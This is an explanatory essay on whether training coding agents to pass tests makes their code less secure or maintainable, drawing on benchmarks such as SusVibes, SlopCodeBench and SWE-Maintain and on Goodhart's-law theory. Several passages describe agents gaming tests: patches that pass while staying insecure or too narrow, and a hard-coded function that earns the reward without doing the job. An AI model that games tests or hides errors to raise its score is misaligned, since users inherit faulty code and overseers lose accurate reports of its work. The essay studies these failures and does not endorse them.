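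In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark from fixes to known vulnerabilities in existing software projects. For each fix, they took the version before it, removed the affected feature and had an agent rewrite the feature from a description of what it should do. Functional tests check the feature, and security tests check for the old vulnerability. The best-performing system, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness, produced working code on 57.0% of the 186 tasks and code that was both working and secure on 11.8%. So about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security.

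One of these solutions was for Django, a widely used web framework. The agent had to write a function that checks a password against the stored one. For an account without a usable password, the secure version performs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version returned immediately. Its answer was correct, but an attacker could measure the response time and work out which usernames exist.

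Newer models do better on SusVibes tasks. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports a rerun by Endor Labs, a company that sells security software. Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code on 37.4%, compared with 60.3% and 19.6% for Fable 5.0, which Endor Labs scored in the same way. These scores can't safely be compared directly with the earlier result, because Endor Labs removed solutions that the model appeared to have memorized and left out some tasks whose security tests required details that nobody would be likely to guess.

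A July 2026 test of four models found a similar gap. Checkmarx, another security company, commissioned and paid for the test, and an outside organization called The Weather Report designed and ran it. The models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, which came from SusVibes and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 24% to 36% of all answers both worked and avoided the flaw. Checkmarx's page for the study, *The Weather Report*, instead gives 24% to 36% as the share of the working code that was secure. On either reading, more than half of the working answers were vulnerable.

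Lagonsin reports that models sometimes named the right defense in their planning notes and then left it out of the program. A general instruction to write secure code added only 1 to 8 points on the repository tasks. When the researchers required a written analysis of possible attacks before coding and a security review afterwards, 47% to 56% of answers were working and secure, but this took four to five times as much computation. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from models not applying what they know.

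*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, which range from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The instructions never mention security. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Several of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was among those evaluated. That model was also used to help write the tests and specifications, although it ranked in the middle.

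These percentages don't estimate how much everyday AI-written code is insecure, because the researchers chose places where a vulnerability was already known to be possible. Wu and colleagues also favored the hardest of their public cases. Some everyday programs, such as one that sorts a list or draws a chart, may give an attacker nothing to exploit.

### Gaps and their causes

Each of these figures describes particular systems at one moment, so it cannot show whether optimizing for tests made other qualities worse. Santos de Moura and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence by comparing three successive releases in each of seven model families. They sampled 100 programs per task on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks, and measured the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure.

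In every family, the newest release wrote more working, secure code than the oldest. No family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. For the newest flagship models, that gap ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's to 28 for Google's. The gap can also understate progress. Between the oldest and newest Google flagships, the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94% while the gap shrank by less than 3 points, so the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 44% to 30%.

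Some specific weaknesses did get worse. In one kind of task, the model writes a program that searches a text for something the caller supplies. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. Code from the newest ones treats the caller's input as a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns, so an attacker can supply a pattern that takes an enormous time to match. This does not show that training on tests was responsible, because successive releases also differ in size, training data and much else.

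Factors other than benchmark tuning could also explain why working code is insecure. On a task that required checking a signed login token, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs from the same models. The difference came from the libraries, since the Python library requires the programmer to specify the signing algorithm before it will decode a token.

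Human programmers also write insecure code, even with no benchmark to optimize for. Zhao and colleagues kept a SusVibes task only if the project's original code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The original programmers would therefore have scored 100% for code that worked and 0% for code that both worked and was secure.

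## Maintainability: what reviewers and later changes reveal

Maintainability is harder to measure than security or speed because it depends on changes that nobody has made yet. Evaluators can ask someone who knows the project to review the code, or they can assign a further change and see how well it goes. The benchmark *SWE-CI* (2026) takes the second approach and counts code as maintainable if it still works correctly after later modifications.

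Most coding benchmarks neither have reviewers read the code nor test how easily it can be changed later. SWE-bench discards each patch once the tests have run and starts the next task from code that human developers wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own work.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Two of them maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, which are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each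 patch.

Reviewers disagree, so METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR counted model patches that failed the tests as rejected, then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

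The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). Only the third is about quality that the tests do not measure. In the other two cases the tests accepted a faulty patch, so the 24-point gap includes testing failures as well as poor maintainability.

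The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional ones had poor code quality. That looks like neglect of quality as the score rose. By contrast, the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR also estimated that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When it kept only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

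METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR also expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the gap could be quite different now.

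Merging is also an imperfect measure of quality. The maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once merged. On GitHub, the decision often has little to do with the code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, looked at 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 71%, and the researchers examined 600 of the rest. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of these, and another 23% duplicated other work. Faults in the code accounted for 22%, mostly failed builds or tests. The researchers' list of eleven reasons why pull requests went unmerged does not include code that works but is hard to read.

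An agent's reputation also seems to affect whether its changes are accepted. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the same project. Neither what the fix did nor the evidence that came with it had a detectable effect on acceptance. Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers reran, 14 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests did not cover.

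Maintainers also accept changes that do little for maintainability, even when the changes are meant to improve it. Refactoring means restructuring code without altering what it does. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 refactoring pull requests from coding agents, of which maintainers had merged 73.5%. Of the merged pull requests, 129 introduced new linter warnings. Most of these warnings were minor, such as overlong lines, and many of the 129 also removed old warnings. An automatic classifier detected an improvement in maintainability in only 14.9% of commits. Many of the other commits were small renamings, which may help a reader even if the classifier doesn't detect an improvement.

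### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to extend their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 project stages, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and its existing code, but no memory of the earlier conversation.

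In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, starting with text searches in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches for structural patterns, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it. The specifications describe only commands and their results, so the agent chooses the internal structure, and it never sees the tests.

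The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the concentration of complexity in a few large functions. Each function f has a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity CC with its number of source lines:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. The second measure is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern) / (all lines).

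A line that is both counts once.

In a program with two functions, the tangled `unique` has 18 lines and a complexity of 9, and the other function has 16 lines and a complexity of 5. Their masses are 9 × √18 = 38.2 and 5 × √16 = 20. Neither function's complexity exceeds the limit of 10, so erosion is 0. If a new requirement treats zero as a special case and the agent adds an `elif` with a third copy of the six-line check, `unique` grows to 25 lines and its complexity to 13, so its mass is 13 × √25 = 65. Erosion rises to 65 / (65 + 20) = 0.76.

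If the duplicate detector catches blocks this short, the three copies contribute 18 duplicated lines. The loop over `range(len(items))` adds one more line because it matches one of the benchmark's wasteful patterns. If the other function has no flagged lines, verbosity is 19/41 = 0.46. Erosion jumps because of the cutoff at 10, though Orlanski and colleagues report that moderate changes to the cutoff do not alter their main results.

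In their tests of 15 models, no agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, where passing also requires that the tests from all earlier checkpoints still succeed. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at the eighth and last. The model had written two nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the shared logic into a separate function. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski argues that agents seem worse in use than their benchmark scores suggest because of this habit of copying and pasting.

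For comparison, the researchers measured 473 public Python projects at up to 30 points in their histories. Average verbosity was 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' code, and average erosion was 0.34 and 0.68, respectively. Erosion also grew faster in the agents' code, by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with 0.005 per sampled commit in the median human project.

The difference in level is large, but the comparison of speeds is less reliable because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while many of the human projects were mature and had commits of every size. The researchers also drew the wasteful patterns partly from habits they had noticed in agents' code, which makes agents more likely to score high on verbosity.

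Asking for better code helped at the start. With a prompt that listed verbose and overcomplicated patterns to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. So at least some of the poor quality comes from what models do by default, which fits METR's guess about prompting. But across models and prompts, quality still declined by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved over time under this prompt. The cleaner code was not more correct, since GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the prompt and 29 without it.

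More recent results appear on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before and while it works.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
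| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting writes less verbose code than the average human project, but all the newer models still put much more of their code's complexity into large functions. Extra effort made Claude Opus 5.5's code cleaner at about four times the cost, but did not raise the number of checkpoints it passed. These rows may not be strictly comparable, because the leaderboard does not list prompts and its three rows for GPT-5.4 match the results that Orlanski and colleagues obtained with three different prompts. The figures are also averages over whole projects, so they do not show whether the quality of newer models' code declines more slowly.

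The erosion score's bigger weakness as a measure of maintainability is that it barely predicts whether the next change will succeed. Its correlation with the pass rate at the following checkpoint was −0.018. Its correlation with the cost of that checkpoint was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for program length.

### Building on agents' code and on human code

A more direct test is to give an agent the same task twice, once in code written by humans and once in code written by an agent. Two research groups did this in 2026 and reached partly different conclusions.

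*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called CodeThread. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks, emptied the functions each task concerned, and had an agent fill them in again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests for existing behavior and still lacked the fix the original task asked for. An agent then attempted the original task in both the agent-written code and the human code.

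Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of tasks in human code and 32.0% in agent code. The individual figures are noisy because each attempt ran only once and one benchmark had just 16 tasks in common across the models. The overall pattern is more reliable. In the 454 cases where an agent succeeded with only one version, it was the human version 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

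The clearest clue in the code to which version would succeed was a difference in how it checked its input or handled errors. Where the agent's code differed from the human's in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. In Python, for instance, `getattr(item, "name")` raises an error if the item has no name, while `getattr(item, "name", None)` returns `None` instead. If no test includes a nameless item, both versions pass, but a later change may depend on the error. Neither the cyclomatic nor the cognitive complexity of the inherited code helped predict which version would succeed.

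But this explains only part of the gap. A language model that examined the failures traced about a fifth of them to such a difference, and the researchers did not identify the cause of most of the others.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used longer sequences in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the first change, then attempts the second and third twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when working on top of their own changes than on top of the developers'. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the difference was 14.0 points.

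The researchers then separated the cases in which the agent's code already failed some of the earlier tests from those in which it passed them all. The percentages are the shares of tasks completed with all earlier tests passing:

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | On the developers' code | On the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

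The scoring accounts for part of the gap in the first row, since a failure left over from an earlier change counts against the agent until someone repairs it. But agents also completed 7.6 points fewer of the new tasks themselves in these cases. In one project, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines incorrectly, then copied the mistake when the next task needed similar logic. In the second row, the agents' own code was as good a starting point as the developers'. Pan and colleagues conclude that the burden agents leave behind is mainly broken behavior, not code that is harder to work with.

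CodeThread still found a disadvantage, even though it started only from agent code that passed the existing tests. The two results differ less than they seem to. For the new task alone, the 95% interval in the second row runs from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so the drop could be as large as several of those in CodeThread. The projects in SWE-Maintain are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the typical developer's fix changed 17 lines. Untidy code is probably more likely to cause trouble in a large project, and CodeThread's biggest drop was on a benchmark with large, multi-file changes.

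An example from SWE-Maintain shows how code can pass every test and still cause later changes to fail. The task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developer defined the name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced `xrange` only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next. Then the project gained new code that used `xrange`, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third change failed in the agent's version. The agent's fix was narrower than the problem, though not especially complex or hard to read. A reviewer who knew that other code would need the name could have caught it.

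### Projects that adopted Cursor

These experiments cover a few changes at most. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) followed real projects for months after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can store instructions for the agent in a settings file, so the date that file first appears shows roughly when a project adopted Cursor. The researchers matched 806 projects that had this file with 1,380 similar ones without it. They used data from the non-adopters and from the months before adoption to estimate how each adopting project would have developed without Cursor, then compared this with what happened.

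In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, warnings from a static analyzer were 30% higher than expected and total cognitive complexity was 42% higher, and both increases lasted. A second analysis linked these increases to fewer lines added later, which suggests that messy code slows development in projects where people and AI work together.

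The study has several limitations. The settings file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much the team used it, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. Teams that adopt Cursor may also differ from others in ways the matching did not account for. The number of lines added is a crude measure of progress, since a good refactoring can leave a program shorter. All the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so most of the evidence comes from much weaker models than today's. The study measures the effect of using a tool, so it cannot show whether benchmark scores had shaped the code the tool wrote.

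### Does readability matter if AI maintains the code?

If agents make most of the changes to a program, people have less need to understand its code. Along these lines, Pan and colleagues advise teams to run the tests from earlier tasks after every change an agent makes, and argue that teams do not need to review the agent's code for style to protect later maintenance. The complexity results support them, since neither erosion in SlopCodeBench nor the usual complexity measures in CodeThread helped much to predict whether the next change would succeed.

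Cleaning up code is also getting easier. The rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared five days after the original. A team could leave its code untidy until someone has a reason to read it. METR also expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. If they do, some patches that its reviewers rejected for style in 2026 might be acceptable in a few years.

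But the proof was unusually easy to rewrite safely, because Lean could check the new version against a fixed statement of the theorem. Ordinary software rarely has such a complete check. Tests missed the narrow `xrange` fix and the changed behavior in 14 of the 30 merged performance fixes. Advice to rely on earlier tests cannot help with behavior that no test covers, so someone has to notice it in the code. Clear code makes that easier for a person and perhaps for a model.

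Readability may still matter despite the weak correlations, because complexity scores capture only part of what makes code easy to understand, as the one-line version of `unique` shows. Some evidence suggests that simpler code helps agents too. In SWE-Maintain, cases where an agent succeeded on agent-written code but not on the developers' code were more common when the agent-written change had lower cognitive complexity, though there were only 53 such cases. In SlopCodeBench, longer programs cost more for agents to extend, and duplicated code makes programs longer.

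For agents that make two or three changes in a row, the evidence favors Pan and colleagues' view that keeping earlier behavior intact matters much more than style. It does not settle the question for projects that last for years or those in which people still approve and repair the code. Having human programmers extend both the agent-written and the human-written versions would test this directly. Patel and colleagues considered doing so but left it out because it would have required recruiting many developers.

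## Why optimising a partial measure might harm the rest

The argument that the pursuit of higher test scores makes code slower, less secure or harder to maintain has four premises:

1. Optimization changes a method only through the score.
2. The score ignores some quality that users want.
3. Raising the score uses up something that this quality needs, or favors low-quality ways of passing.
4. Nothing else holds the quality up.

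If all four are true, the unmeasured quality falls, which is degradation. The first two alone imply only that any change in that quality is a by-product of optimising the score. The quality could stay the same, which is neglect, or even rise with the score. Most of the dispute is therefore about the last two.

### A worker with one measured task

Economists developed a version of this argument for employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses plans to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Piece rates, which pay factory workers for each item they make, create the same problem. Workers may produce more items of lower quality or, if someone checks quality, take worse care of the machines.

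In the main version of the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because some work is pleasant.

A homeowner hires a building contractor who is happy to work ten hours. The homeowner wants the work done carefully and finished early, but only the finishing time can be measured. For a fixed fee, the contractor does not mind how the hours are split and follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing early, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor spends all ten on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed fee is the better contract, assuming that a job done with no care is worthless.

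The result is so abrupt because the two tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning an hour on either takes the same effort from the contractor. It also suggests that the employer could weaken the reward for the measured task, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. With coding agents, the second remedy might mean that one agent gets the tests to pass and another tidies the code.

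### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the same idea to AI. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world but give a robot an objective that includes only some of them. A shared limit restricts how high the attributes can go together. The robot keeps raising its objective, which is its only connection to what people want.

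Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed capacity to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that the system starts with 1 for each measured attribute and 7 for each omitted one, that it always treats the two in each pair alike, and that no attribute can go below zero:

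| State | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best for the objective | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing a partial measure first helps people and then leaves them worse off than at the start. The qualities the measure omits decline throughout, even while the product as a whole is still improving.

The unmeasured attributes fall from the beginning only because the starting state uses the whole limit of 100. A system that started with 1, 1, 5 and 5 would use 52, and could raise both measured attributes to 5 without lowering the others. A coding model may also start below its limit. If it learns how a library works, it can pass more tests without writing worse code.

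A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually does unlimited harm. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute the objective omits must be able to fall very low. The second condition is doubtful for a program that has to pass tests, because even a tangled program does what the tests check, and its owner can pay to replace it. The first theorem does not require this condition, but it describes only the end of the optimization process.

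### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Shared limits are one reason that improving a measure can fail to advance the goal it stands for. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants of this problem.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high measurement usually reflects both a good result and lucky noise. The result is worse than measured, but still better than it would have been without selection.

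In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among typical attempts at a task, programs that pass more tests might also be better organized, but the few that pass even the hardest tests might rely on many special cases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal, but someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful programmers may write code that passes tests and handles bad input well, but training a model to pass tests need not improve how its code handles bad input.

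Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The hard-coded version of `unique` resembles this, since passing the tests brings the reward even though the code doesn't remove repeats.

None of the four variants implies that an unmeasured quality must fall. Manheim and Garrabrant note that even where an intervention weakens the link between measure and goal, the overall outcome may be no worse than if nobody had optimised.

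### Keeping the best of 16

A simple calculation shows what decides the matter. Suppose that a system draws 16 programs, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Express score and quality in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that the two follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable form of the bell curve. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected quality of the program that the system keeps is

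correlation × 1.77.

This works because quality is then the sum of a part proportional to the score and a remainder unrelated to it. Selecting by score changes the first part but leaves the average remainder at zero. For 1,000 programs, the expected maximum is 3.24 instead of 1.77.

| Correlation between score and quality | Change in quality, best of 16 | Change in quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
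| 0.3 | +0.53 | +0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.53 | −0.97 |

Selecting for a measured quality can therefore improve or harm an unmeasured one, depending on whether the two are positively or negatively correlated. Harder selection makes the change larger but does not alter its direction. Kadam reports a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and structural quality for a set of C# tasks, which would give an increase of 0.13 standard deviations in structural quality. But the relevant correlation is the one among a single system's attempts at the same task, which could be quite different.

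Many programs tie with a full score, so test results do not follow a bell curve either. If the system keeps any program that passes every test, the expected quality is the average among passing programs, and drawing more samples after one has passed does not change it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the measure becomes less useful as a guide only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, so that huge errors are much more common than huge successes, the highest measurements mostly reflect error, and stricter selection can do harm. In such cases, even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting less than the top 49% could be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1%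 would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed, the goal still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. That condition guarantees a positive correlation between measure and goal, so the result agrees with the top row of the table. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur with the least valuable outcomes, so selection drives the goal toward its minimum. In one version, doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value.

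These extreme results apply poorly to unit tests, because no program can pass more than 100% of them, which rules out rare, enormous scores. But scores below that limit could still correlate negatively with the quality the tests do not measure.

A more capable system can also find solutions that a weaker one would never sample, and score may relate to quality differently among those solutions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result of this kind for fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, an agent with suitably limited abilities produces valuable results, but a sufficiently capable one produces catastrophic results.

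One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Random changes to the code would do little damage, because an incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted. The theorem assumes, roughly, that pursuing an arbitrary goal very competently would usually turn out far worse than doing nothing. This example is much more extreme than fixing one bug in a benchmark, but it is a reason not to assume that a harmless correlation in today's models will last.

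### Does optimization act only through the score?

The first premise, read strictly, is false for a finished commercial model. Developers train on several objectives, read some of the outputs and hear complaints from users. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests would not have rewarded.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training does not fully optimise even a system's own learning objective, which is at best a proxy for what people want. This weakens arguments about the end state of optimisation, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, because training may stop while the score and the unmeasured qualities are still rising together.

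Developers can also revise the objective while the robot is pursuing it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people rewrite the objective at regular intervals to cover the attributes where a small increase would currently help them most. Total value then keeps rising, provided that the robot does not change the attributes too much between revisions and lowers omitted ones only when doing so helps its objective. If the robot might lower omitted attributes even when this doesn't help its objective, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

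The premise is much closer to the truth for a single automated stage. When a program rewrites a harness and keeps whichever version scores best, or reinforcement learning rewards only test results, no information about readability enters the process. So the argument applies better to particular stages of development than to a model's whole history.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reasonably take it as an axiom that scores leave some qualities out. They argue that the omissions grow as agents get more tools, because evaluators also have to check how the tools work together. Five tools form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the number of pairs, it will cover a shrinking share of the qualities. Their argument does not establish whether optimising the score makes the missed qualities worse.

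### Does passing tests come at the expense of quality?

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes if working on one makes working on the other harder, and complements if it makes working on the other easier. The contractor's tasks were perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for complements, and the prediction can then reverse.

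Suppose that a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ hours on thinking skills, which it does not. The personal cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − s(t₁ + t₂),

where s is the teacher's willingness to work without a bonus and c says how the tasks interact. If basic skills earn a bonus of a per hour, the teacher's best choice satisfies two equations:

t₁ + c·t₂ = s + a

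t₂ + c·t₁ = s

With s set so that the teacher starts with four hours on each task, a bonus of 3 has these effects:

| Relationship | c | s | Basic skills | Thinking skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 6 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 4 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 2 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 6 |

The same bonus degrades the unmeasured quality in the first row, leaves it neglected in the second and improves it in the third. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward the measured task more strongly when the tasks are complements.

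There are good reasons to think that clear code is more likely to be correct. If a program does each thing in one place, a mistake there needs only one correction, whereas the tangled `unique` needs two. A language model's earlier lines also affect what it writes next, so misleading names could cause it to make mistakes, as they would a person. If clear code is easier to get right, training on tests should produce more of it.

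Other features of the scoring, however, reward worse code. Restructuring a project before fixing a bug risks breaking an existing test, and the scoring gives no credit for a tidier structure. If a narrow patch passes 60% of the time and a patch that restructures first passes 50%, training on test results will favor the narrow patch. Hiding errors can also raise the score, since a program that returns `None` for a missing value may pass a test that it would have failed by raising an error.

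The effect probably differs from one unmeasured quality to another. In Kadam's tests, more capable models wrote more maintainable code but not more efficient code. On SlopCodeBench, the prompt that made GPT-5.5's code cleaner also made the model pass fewer checkpoints. This suggests some conflict between clean code and passing tests, although prompting is not the same as training. Even without a conflict, improvements may not spread. Shibaev and colleagues found that training on records of SWE-bench-style work brought little or no gain on other coding tasks, even within Django, the project that supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. If training on one kind of coding task does not reliably help with others, it may not improve readability much either.

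### What else could hold quality up?

The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example teach some thinking skills without being paid for it. A language model may likewise keep writing sensible names and short functions when the reward doesn't depend on them, because it saw many of them in human code before anyone trained it on test results.

Wang and Huang include something like this in their model. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, guided partly by the score and partly by what its principal wants. They prove that qualities outside the score get less effort than they would in the ideal division, or at best the same. Because the comparison is with an ideal and not with an earlier system, the result doesn't prove that those qualities got worse.

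Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one counts toward the score, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with 100 units of effort that gives equal weight to the score and to the principal's wishes will spend 80 units on the measured quality and 20 on the other, reaching levels of 8.9 and 4.5. The ideal split is even and would give 7.1 for both. An earlier agent that divided only 20 units equally would have reached 3.2 for each, so the unmeasured quality has risen but is still well below the ideal.

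A model can also gradually lose habits during training. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is usually based on KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible outputs. In theory, the best model under this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

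Suppose the original model writes a clear passing program 20% of the time, a tangled passing program 10% of the time and a failing program otherwise. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.5, the shares become 51%, 25% and 24%. The pass rate rises from 30% to 76%, but clear programs still outnumber tangled ones by two to one among those that pass, because the reward ignores clarity.

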